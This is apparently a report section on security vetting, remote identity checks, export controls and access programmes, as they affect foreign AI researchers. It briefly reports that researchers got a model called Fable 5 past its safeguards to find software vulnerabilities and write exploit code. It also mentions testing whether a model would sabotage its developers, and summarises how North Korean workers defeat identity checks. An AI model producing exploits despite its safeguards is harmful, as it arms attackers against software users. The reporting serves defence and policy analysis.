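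The argument supports asking newcomers for more evidence, but a fixed number of years is only a rough way to get it. After a decade in London, the biologist will have ten years that British investigators can examine, but her life in Brazil will be no easier to check than on the day she arrived. The extra years help if recent conduct matters most, and SEAD-4 tells officials to consider how recent any misconduct was. But under a residence rule, she gets no credit for good evidence from Brazil, even if she could supply it on her first day.

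### Do foreign-born applicants fare worse?

The largest study of outcomes found no clear difference by birthplace. Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023), in *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON’s Personnel Security*, analysed the records of 976,858 people who served in or worked for the US Navy and Marine Corps between 2017 and 2019. As far as they knew, nobody had tested for such disparities in federal vetting before. For military personnel, they also had data on country of birth and whether the person was a US citizen at birth. The table covers those who were in a position to receive a clearance decision. A statement of reasons is the notice that the government intends to refuse or withdraw a clearance.

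| Group | People | Statement of reasons | Clearance refused or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in North America | 213,228 | 1.37% | 0.52% |
| Born in Latin America or the Caribbean | 6,441 | 1.52% | 0.56% |
| Born in Europe | 2,992 | 1.37% | 0.64% |
| Born in Asia | 9,553 | 1.21% | 0.50% |
| Born in Africa | 2,155 | 1.81% | 0.70% |
| US citizen at birth | 217,013 | 1.37% | 0.52% |
| Not a US citizen at birth | 17,367 | 1.39% | 0.56% |

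None of these differences was statistically significant. The African-born group had the highest rates, but its 0.70 per cent was only 15 people, compared with about 11 expected at the North American rate. A gap of four people could easily be chance, though a modest real difference would be hard to detect in a group this small. About 6 per cent of cases had no clear yes or no, for instance because they were still pending, and this share was almost the same whether or not the person was a citizen at birth.

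Lo and colleagues suggest that standardised procedures may keep bias out, since most of the process takes place without investigators meeting the applicant. They also acknowledge that the Navy's entry standards may discourage people with debts or drug offences from applying. In any case, birthplace is a poor guide to whether an applicant's record has gaps, since someone born in Ghana who moved to Ohio at three has an American record as full as anyone's.

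The study did not measure waiting times, and other evidence on them is weak. In Australia, a public sector union claimed that about a quarter of applicants to the foreign ministry's graduate programme had lost their places because of vetting delays, according to The Conversation's *Why security vetting in Australia can be detrimental to diversity*. The same article mentions anecdotal evidence that people born overseas or with family there wait longer. ClearanceJobs' *Is There Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2022) points out that official American reports on timeliness cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. These reports may miss the problem, because applicants with complicated foreign histories are probably over-represented in the slowest tenth.

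Researchers often lack the data to investigate further. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022) could not compare outcomes by race because American officials do not collect racial data from clearance applicants. Lo and colleagues overcame this by linking clearance files to military personnel records. A later RAND study, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), suggested letting applicants volunteer this information for separate, independent analysis.

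British police figures show larger gaps, but they are hard to interpret. The Metropolitan Police reported that 88.6 per cent of applicants to become officers passed vetting over five years. But in its breakdown by ethnicity, 33 of the 48 applicants in the African category failed, as did 19 of the 30 in the Caribbean category. These groups are small, and the figures leave out people who later won an appeal. The breakdown also covers only ethnicity, so a reader cannot separate the effect of a residence rule from that of criminal records, money problems or prejudice.

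Kent Police concluded that their residence rule had no potential to affect one nationality more than another. That is hard to believe, even if the rule applies to everyone on the same terms, because it turns away recent arrivals.

None of these studies covers AI researchers. The Navy result may apply to foreign-born Americans who grew up in the United States and now want a clearance for AI work, because officials judge them under the same guidelines. It has little bearing on the São Paulo biologist, because the study compares people whose cases reached a decision, and she would probably be ruled out before then.

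## Why do some checks require a person to appear in person?

Even if the São Paulo biologist could supply every record an investigator wanted, an employer might still ask her to come to London or San Francisco. Employers and governments want people to appear in person to prove who they are, answer questions, or work under supervision. An identity check or interview takes one visit at most, but supervised work may mean moving to another country.

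### Fraud in remote hiring

North Korea has given employers good reason to be wary of staff they have never met. The FBI's public warning of 13 October 2026, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, describes thousands of state-controlled IT workers who try to get remote jobs at Western companies, often under stolen identities. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of their earnings and uses the money for nuclear weapons, among other things.

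Matthew Knoot's case in Nashville shows the usual method. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, several companies thought they had hired an American called "Andrew M." and posted laptops to Knoot's home. The conspirators had stolen the real Andrew M.'s identity. Knoot installed remote desktop software on the laptops, which let a North Korean in China do the work while appearing to be in Nashville. Investigators call this a laptop farm. In May 2026 a judge sentenced Knoot to 18 months in prison.

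Other networks were much larger. One used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In September 2026, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas within five days and seized about 187 devices, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI, found an average of two new cases a day that month. These are counts of detected cases and don't show what share of remote applicants are impostors.

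The clearest documented case at an AI company involves a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used the contractor's laptop to access its files without permission. The Justice Department says the stolen data included material marked as controlled under US arms export rules, but does not mention model weights. Prosecutors leave most victims in these cases unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a leading AI developer has hired one of these workers.

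Government hiring has failed too. In July 2026 the FBI discovered a North Korean remote worker at a US federal agency, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*. The FBI official who disclosed the case found it "a little bit baffling" that the person had got through the agency's process. The FBI has not named the agency or said what the worker could access, and outside experts thought a contractor had probably employed the worker.

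A multinational warning published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) on 31 July 2026, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), recommends in-person interviews as one way for online job platforms to verify identity. The same alert warns that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins, some of whom make contact in person. The FBI has found the workers paying Americans to attend interviews, take urine tests and even submit fingerprints. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that accomplices in the United States can defeat the document check that American employers must carry out on new staff.

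A required visit would stop an operative working alone from China, but one with a willing accomplice might get past it. The accomplice would still have to meet the employer in person and risk prison. An employer also can't tell from a single meeting who will be doing the work three months later, so the FBI recommends checking identity throughout a person's employment.

Honest foreign applicants can also come under suspicion. The IC3 alert lists clumsy machine translation and offers to work below the market rate as warning signs, and a genuine researcher in Lagos might show both. According to the FBI, North Korean workers subcontract tasks to freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria, which could make employers warier of real applicants from those countries. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and screening out qualified applicants.

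### Proving identity from another country

The biologist could prove her identity without leaving São Paulo if her employer accepted a remote check. She would photograph her passport, and software or a trained person would look for signs of forgery. If the passport had a chip, her phone could read it, and the software would check the Brazilian government's digital signature on the data. A forger may be able to print a convincing photo page but cannot produce that signature without the government's secret key.

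She would then take a live picture of her face for comparison with the passport photo. Liveness detection software would check whether a real person was in front of the camera, since a fraudster might hold up a printed photo or a screen. The employer could also require a trained agent to watch her complete each step by video.

The current American standard for these checks is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4, 2025), which defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) for online services. The table summarises the rules in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, which grade documents as fair, strong or superior.

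| Requirement | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully remote check | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Trained agent | Optional | Optional | Required, in the room or by video through equipment the provider controls |
| Documents | One | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Biometric sample, such as a face or fingerprint | Optional | Optional | Provider must collect and keep one |

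A passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider can verify the issuing government's signature on the chip. Otherwise it may still count as strong, but the applicant needs a second document to reach IAL2. The provider must also compare her details with an "authoritative or credible source", which an American company may struggle to find for a Brazilian. A verified chip solves both problems. Under these rules, she could reach IAL2 without any British or American records, so living abroad should matter much less for identity checks than for the credit and police checks discussed earlier.

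IAL3 accepts the same standard of documents as IAL2. The extra assurance comes from the biometric sample and from an agent who oversees the session on site. The agent may instead attend by video through a kiosk or other device that the provider controls. In that case, the provider must monitor the whole session, read documents with built-in scanners and protect the equipment from tampering.

One vendor says it can do this without any travel. Trust Swiftly's *NIST IAL3 Identity Proofing for FedRAMP High (Class D)* advertises a kit with a tablet and passport reader that the company sends to a person's home or office, where one of its agents joins by video. Customers would need their independent assessor to accept this claim. If assessors do, even the highest level will require special equipment but not a trip to a research hub. A later section considers whether local verification centres could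 offer the same service.

The standard makes some exceptions for people who cannot complete the usual steps. At IAL2, a provider may post a code to an applicant's home if face comparison fails or the applicant lacks suitable technology. The address must come from the applicant's documents, and an authoritative source must confirm it, so this option would not help a refugee with no settled home. NIST also provides for trusted referees, who are trained to make decisions about applicants who lack the normal evidence.

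NIST wrote these rules for online services, and private employers can choose their own methods. An AI company might accept less than IAL2 for a remote contractor, or insist on a visit even if the contractor could meet IAL3 from home.

### How often do remote checks fail?

Document inspection seems to be the weakest step. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports high rates of both accepted forgeries and rejected genuine documents. One product accepted just under 5.7 per cent of fraudulent documents, which met the department's minimum standard for false acceptances. Another rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of fakes.

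A third product rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents but accepted over 10 per cent of fraudulent ones, so it accepted fraudulent documents at more than three times the rate of genuine ones.

Products that match a face to a document did better. The department tested 16 of them with 1,632 volunteers using ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals.

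Liveness detection products varied widely in accuracy. The best of the 18 products in the 2025 tests let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round, the median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2 per cent, but the worst product's was 88 per cent. The type of smartphone also made a significant difference, so an honest applicant may fail because of her phone.

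These tests used fakes that someone holds up to a camera. A fraudster can also feed false video directly into a call, which the error rates above do not cover. According to IBTimes UK, the FBI says North Korean workers use AI to forge identity documents and take part in video interviews, including with deepfakes. It is unclear how often these deepfakes succeed.

Even recorded video can fool people. In November 2026, the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* described a scheme in which hackers took over a messaging account and invited the owner's contacts to a fake video meeting. They played old webcam footage of the owner, pretended there was a technical fault and offered a "fix" that installed malicious software. The hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months.

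The hackers had an advantage because they ran the meeting software. In a remote identity check, the employer or its provider chooses the software and can ask the applicant to do something unexpected, such as turn her head. NIST requires providers of supervised video sessions to guard against injected and altered video. These precautions should make fraud harder, but an employer cannot say how much harder without measured attack rates.

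There is less evidence on whether the products work equally well for everyone. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* claims that the company alone kept false matches below 0.01 per cent when impostors resembled the real person in age, sex or other demographic traits. Because this result covers only impostors who pass, it does not show whether genuine Nigerian or Brazilian applicants fail more often than Americans.

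People whose documents have no chip are likely to face more errors, because reading a signed chip avoids much of the visual inspection that performed badly in the tests. A vendor may also not recognise some identity cards at all, which would leave their owners with no remote option except a passport.

### Does an interviewer need to be in the room?

The British government usually holds Developed Vetting interviews by video, even though this clearance gives access to TOP SECRET material. An AI company would therefore need a particular reason to fly an applicant in for less sensitive work.

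One reason is that an interviewer on a video call cannot see the whole room. Holland & Knight describe interviews in which an accomplice sits in front of the camera while a North Korean worker answers the real questions by phone or chat, claiming technical trouble as an excuse. A friend could also prompt an applicant from behind the laptop, or a relative could be in the room to make sure she says nothing awkward.

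A local office could handle most of this. Staff would check the applicant's passport, confirm that she was alone and stay with her while the interviewer joined by video. The office would be less useful in a country whose government might be listening, because an applicant may not speak freely about pressure from its officials. A meeting in another country would give her more privacy, although her family at home might still be at risk.

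### What does one visit involve?

Suppose a London employer wants to see the biologist and her passport once. Brazilians can make short visits to Britain without a visa, though they need an electronic travel authorisation. If she left São Paulo on Monday night, she would arrive on Tuesday, attend the appointment on Wednesday and get home on Thursday. She would lose three working days and spend roughly 23 hours in the air for a check that might take less than an hour.

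San Francisco would be harder to reach. She would need a US visitor visa, which normally requires an interview at a US consulate and fingerprints. So a US official in São Paulo would have checked her identity in person before she flew to California for a company to check it again.

The fare, hotel and lost pay would probably add up to more than the official fees. An employer could cover these expenses, but it cannot make a consulate grant a visa. If the consulate refused, the employer might struggle to tell her from an impostor making excuses not to appear.

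Only some applicants need to make a separate trip for an in-person check. Someone who is moving to London for a job can show her passport on her first day, before the employer gives her any sensitive access. The trip is mainly a burden for people who would keep working from abroad, such as remote contractors and outside testers, who are also the people an employer is least likely to meet through normal work. For them, a supervised video session or a visit to a local office could replace the trip if the employer accepted the remaining risk of fraud.

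### Supervised work and office days

Supervised work is much harder to move off-site. In a controlled room, staff can keep out phones and cameras, and colleagues can see who is using each computer. These precautions work against both impostors and thieves with genuine passports. The draft SL5 security standard for AI developers also includes controlled rooms, which the next section discusses.

The North Korean cases show what an employer cannot see when people work from home. According to the FBI, most of the workers have to record their screens so that their managers can track what they do. They record on their own devices, which may be several connections away from the employer's laptop, so security software on the laptop could miss it. An honest employee's flatmate could also photograph the screen without leaving a trace on the computer.

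Many employers require office attendance even when the work does not need a controlled room. The AI Security Institute's minimum of three days a week in the office also applies to its agent-risk team, and comes to 138 days a year over 46 working weeks. The institute offers hybrid working, so staff can presumably do part of the job at home, and the rule probably has as much to do with teamwork as with security.

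A more sensitive post can require fewer days in the office. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an engineer to build and test AI-enabled cyberattacks. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, but the institute expects staff in its London office only four days a month, though it says some roles require more. Someone in Edinburgh could make those trips by train, but the São Paulo biologist would have to fly over every month, even if she grouped the days together.

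She would also have to meet the residence rule. Turing's advert says many of its defence and security roles typically require five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK "or a NATO country", so years in Canada might count, but years in Brazil would not.

For ordinary office days, an employer could let her work from home or from a shared office in São Paulo. Colleagues would have less informal contact, but security rules would not necessarily prevent the arrangement. Sensitive material would require a local room with trusted staff and protected equipment, as well as legal permission to send the material to Brazil. A video call could not provide these safeguards, because a supervisor would see only what the camera showed. Supervised remote workspaces, which a later section examines, might suit material that is confidential but not classified. The American ban on giving classified work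 to foreign employees abroad would still apply, even in a well-guarded room in São Paulo.

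## What do AI companies require of foreign staff and outside researchers?

AI companies don't have to follow the governments' vetting rules. A company in San Francisco could hire the São Paulo biologist without requiring a minimum period of residence, and most of its jobs would not need a clearance. Export law could still limit what the company may show her, and employment law restricts how it may investigate her. If she stayed in Brazil and asked to test a restricted model as an outside researcher, her access would depend mainly on the developer's own rules.

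### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of technology with both civil and military uses. Its controls also cover "deemed exports", which are transfers to foreign persons inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export can involve technology or source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read.

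A company can make a deemed export without handing over a file. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a conversation can count as a release, as can letting someone look at equipment in a way that reveals how it works. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013, justify the rule on the ground that people pass on know-how most effectively by working side by side.

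A company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country. BIS generally determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An Indian engineer who becomes a permanent resident of the UK counts as British, even while working in California, as long as she keeps that status. The biologist counts as Brazilian today, but if she first became a permanent resident of the UK, an American company could probably show her any technology it may share with a British colleague.

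Many AI safety researchers will never need a licence. The rules do not cover published information or what BIS calls fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. An academic study of an openly released model would normally qualify, but a confidential evaluation inside a company would not. A university team might lose the exemption if it lets a company restrict what the team publishes. Work outside the exemption requires a licence only if the technology is of a kind that needs one for the person's country.

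When a licence is needed, the employer must apply separately for each foreign person. It sends BIS copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, and a résumé that explains any gaps in work or education and lists any military service, including compulsory service. It also describes exactly what the person will do and attaches a technology control plan. BIS's policy is to approve the application if the employer accepts its conditions and BIS sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people. The employer then reports every year on the person's job and immigration status.

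Getting this licence would be much easier for the biologist than getting a security clearance. She could supply most of the paperwork herself, and BIS sets no minimum period of American residence. The licence would lapse if her visa did, but her employer would no longer need a licence if she got a green card.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an export control on the weights of advanced models. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, confirms that the withdrawal removed the control on weights. Officials can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as they did with Anthropic's in June.

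### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that showed how to exploit one.

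Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

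Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Checking users' passports would not have been enough, because a French passport does not show whether its owner has a green card and is therefore exempt from the licence requirement. Anthropic would also have had to know where each user was, because the letter covered exports to every country. As worded, it affected even a US citizen working in Singapore.

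Many people also use a model without an account with its developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns employers that workplace software and automated agents may send requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic could not have checked these staff at login because they never logged in to its service.

The letter allowed Anthropic to apply for licences. But if BIS had followed its usual practice of one foreign person per application, the company would have had to file a separate application for every foreign employee who needed the models. It could not have done the same for millions of customers.

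### The interim list

Two weeks later, the government restored access for some organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

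The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The table shows who needed a licence, based on the published wording of the letters and the usual legal meaning of "foreign person". In practice, everyone lost access on 12 June, including people who needed no licence.

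| Person | Licence needed from 12 June? | After the letter of 26 June? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | No | No |
| Green-card holder in San Francisco | No | No |
| US citizen in Singapore, no listed employer | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilian on a work visa, employed by Anthropic | Yes | Not for Mythos 5, but still for Fable 5 |
| Brazilian on a work visa, employed by a listed organisation | Yes | Not for Mythos 5, but still for Fable 5 |
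| Independent researcher in São Paulo | Yes | Yes |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one built for the public. This makes some sense if officials trusted the listed employers to supervise their staff, since Anthropic could not supervise the public in the same way. But the exemption depended on a person's employer, so an independent researcher with the same nationality and skills could not qualify.

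Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained an extra safety filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to return it to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

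### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

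The law firm found both uses novel. Customers of Fable 5 sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back without receiving the model. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which BIS would not need if it already had that power. The military intelligence rule is also limited to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

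One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. The government lifted it before the courts had settled whether it was lawful, so developers still don't know whether the government could issue another. BIS withdrew the control on model weights in November, but that would not prevent a new order, because Lutnick had relied on other powers.

The government had reason for concern, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic says that less capable models, including some from its competitors, could find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report, which Fable 5 had found. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the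 problem.

### What employers may ask and refuse

Some employers respond to export rules by rejecting foreign applicants, but the rules don't require this. BIS states that its regulations do not govern hiring. In its example, a company may employ an Indian engineer who once worked for a blacklisted organisation, as long as she is allowed to work in the United States. The company needs a licence to show her a technology only if it would need one to send that technology to India.

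US anti-discrimination law also generally bars employers with four or more staff from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, under the Immigration and Nationality Act. Largely the same groups need no deemed-export licence. An AI company that advertised a job for "US citizens only" and cited export control as the reason would therefore be excluding permanent residents whom export control does not affect.

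The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A company can therefore hire only citizens for a post that needs a security clearance.

The biologist would have less protection. Because she would need a work visa, the ban on citizenship discrimination would not cover her, and a company could decline to sponsor her or to apply for an export licence. A separate ban on national origin discrimination would still prevent an employer from rejecting an applicant in the United States because she was born in Brazil or has Brazilian ancestry, but the biologist might find it hard to tell which of these reasons led to a rejection.

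California also limits the investigation itself. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing and get their written consent, and the firm generally may not report convictions more than seven years old. A company in San Francisco can still run a thorough check, but it cannot secretly hire investigators to question an applicant's friends.

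These laws were not written with AI companies in mind, and they make it harder to follow the advice that companies screen their staff more like governments do. A private employer can't consult secret files or demand a person's whole history, as an intelligence agency can, so it has to rely on what the applicant tells it and what the law allows it to find.

### How deep should a company's checks go?

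AI companies publish little about how they screen their own staff. The June episode shows that Anthropic employed foreign nationals. At least some of them probably worked with Mythos 5, since Lutnick exempted them as a group. It therefore seems unlikely that the company generally required US citizenship for access to its strongest models.

The most detailed public proposal is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for models that a company considers too dangerous to lose. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft notes that this does not imply endorsement. It is version 0.1, and no company has to follow it.

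The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the position brings someone to the protected models. The levels range from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights.

| Level | Checks | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months at level 1 | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
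| 3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | As above, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Must report travel; a second person must approve critical operations |
| 5 | As level 4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone would fill in the disclosure form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86" after the questionnaire for American security clearances. The company would check the answers against sources that private employers can lawfully use. It would lack access to the intelligence and police files that make government investigations more thorough, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited".

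They would make up for some of this with controlled rooms. Anyone who handles protected material would have to work in what the draft calls a Red Zone, with interlocking doors at each entrance and shielding to stop electronic signals from leaking out. At least two people at level 5 would have to be present at all times, and anyone below that level, including those who had passed the level 4 interviews, would need a level 5 escort.

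This would affect safety researchers as much as engineers. Someone who studies a model's internal workings needs direct access to its weights, and the draft puts such work in the most isolated part of the network, so researchers could not do it from home. The network could include offices in several places, so a company might in principle build a Red Zone in São Paulo, but it would have to meet the same standards as one in San Francisco. Few companies would pay for that to accommodate one researcher.

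### Foreign staff under the draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues include equivalent screening standards for non-US citizens and for offices abroad among their open questions. The biologist could fill in the form, but the company would still have to decide whether a Brazilian police certificate and a reference from a Brazilian university were as good as American records. If it insisted on American records, she would have much the same problem as with a British clearance.

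Another question in the draft, whether private checks are good enough for level 5, could matter more to foreign staff. If they are not, companies may need government help, for example through contracts that involve classified information. Such help would give vetters better records, but the citizenship rule for clearances would exclude most foreign researchers at a company that used a classified contract to clear its staff.

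Congress could avoid this by giving companies a way to request government checks without putting their staff through the clearance system. Thiergart and colleagues mention new legal authority and information sharing as possible routes. They do not say whether either would cover foreign nationals.

They also ask whether companies could carry out the proposed monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, and name California's law on investigative reports as one obstacle. Many leading AI developers are headquartered in California, so the law could limit use of the standard where companies most need it.

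### Which models can outsiders use?

Researchers who don't work for an AI company can use whatever it sells to the public, and some get free credits to spend on it. The credits don't give access to anything the company withholds. To test a restricted model, a researcher has to join a trusted access programme.

The table compares some of the routes open in 2026. The conditions listed come from the companies' announcements and from press, legal and academic accounts.

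| Route | What it gives | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Public model with strong safeguards | Users worldwide |
| OpenAI and Anthropic researcher access programmes | Credits | Academic or non-profit researchers who apply |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists (Anthropic) | Free or discounted seats | Verified scientific research groups |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Specialised access | Eligible life-science organisations |
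| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Model with tighter restrictions on who may use it | Vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences |
| GPT-5.6 at its first release (OpenAI) | Early access to a new model | A short list of partners approved by the government |

The more sensitive the model, the more access seems to depend on belonging to an organisation that the developer already trusts. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in September, when the public got Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI describing this as a short-term step at the government's request.

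Researchers left out of these programmes are at a disadvantage even if they can use the public version. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When a filter stops a question about software vulnerabilities, an older, less capable model answers instead. A security researcher in Lagos who wants to find and fix flaws may therefore get worse help than a vetted partner doing the same work.

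Outsiders can still contribute to safety without joining a programme. In June, Anthropic invited security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards through HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. They could do this with the public model, so Anthropic didn't have to trust them with Mythos 5. This suits people who want to attack safeguards, but it would not help the São Paulo biologist find out what a model can do without them.

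### The institution filter

In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined how developers, universities and public bodies give academics access to advanced AI. She found 15 programmes and studied the ten that were open to applications and met her other criteria on 19 September 2026. Four were Anthropic's, two were OpenAI's, and the other four came from an American public agency, the University of Toronto, a Connecticut consortium and Stanford University. Google appears only through the cloud credits that Stanford gives out.

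Five of the ten programmes accepted only applicants from certain types of institution, so an independent researcher would be rejected however good her identity documents and references. The biologist would probably also struggle with the four programmes run by North American bodies if she had no colleague at an eligible institution there, though Lavinda did not test this.

Lavinda coded the documents with help from AI models, in two separate passes. Both passes gave the same result on the institution filter for every programme. This makes a simple misreading less likely, but two passes with similar tools can share a mistake that two people working independently might not. Results often differed on vaguer questions. For example, the number of programmes that failed to state who was liable for how the access was used was five in one pass and seven in the other.

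Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions, such as a requirement that only a university administrator could meet, but both passes found only three across all ten programmes. Uncertainty about what happens after an award was more common. In eight or nine programmes, depending on the pass, the public terms did not clearly show that researchers could use the award as intended without some action by their institution. This count includes unclear cases, so it does not show how many researchers or programmes ran into trouble.

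She then described a case from her own experience. A scientific team at an American university had won a workspace with 25 seats, and Lavinda was the lead researcher. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data and what approval they would need. She got an automatic receipt, but 18 days later she still had no substantive answer.

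One unanswered email is weak evidence. The university had not refused, and the date of the request comes from Lavinda's own account. But the case illustrates how someone with a university post can meet a programme's institutional requirement and then be held up by the university's own review, whether or not the developer trusts her. An independent researcher doesn't need an IT department's approval, but half of these programmes would not admit her.

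Lavinda recorded ten features of each programme, including stated eligibility, paperwork and how long access lasts. She did not separately record which countries a programme accepts, which identity documents it requires or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Her figures therefore can't show whether a Brazilian professor has the same chance as an American one. Employees who fail British vetting can appeal under government policy, but a private developer generally has no duty to offer outsiders an appeal. A researcher it turns down may never learn whether the reason was her country, her employer or too few records to check.

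### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators would see more than ordinary outside testers but would not be employees. It is unclear whether they will face any nationality or clearance requirements.

Export law would also apply to outside researchers, because BIS's rules cover visitors and visiting researchers as well as employees. A British evaluator in San Francisco without a green card might therefore need a licence to see controlled source code, but probably not to read a safety report that the company intended to publish.

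If a company adopted the draft SL5 standard, an outside evaluator would also need level 5 vetting or a constant escort to enter the rooms where staff handle the most sensitive models. An escort would let her in sooner, but an employee of the company she was evaluating would be beside her the whole time. If the work involved classified information, she would ordinarily have to be an American citizen.

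Companies could reduce the problem by deciding early which material an evaluator needs to see. An evaluator checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures may need internal records but no weights or source code, while one testing whether a model would sabotage its developers' work may need much deeper access. Applying a single nationality rule to both would exclude foreign evaluators from work that involves little legally restricted material.

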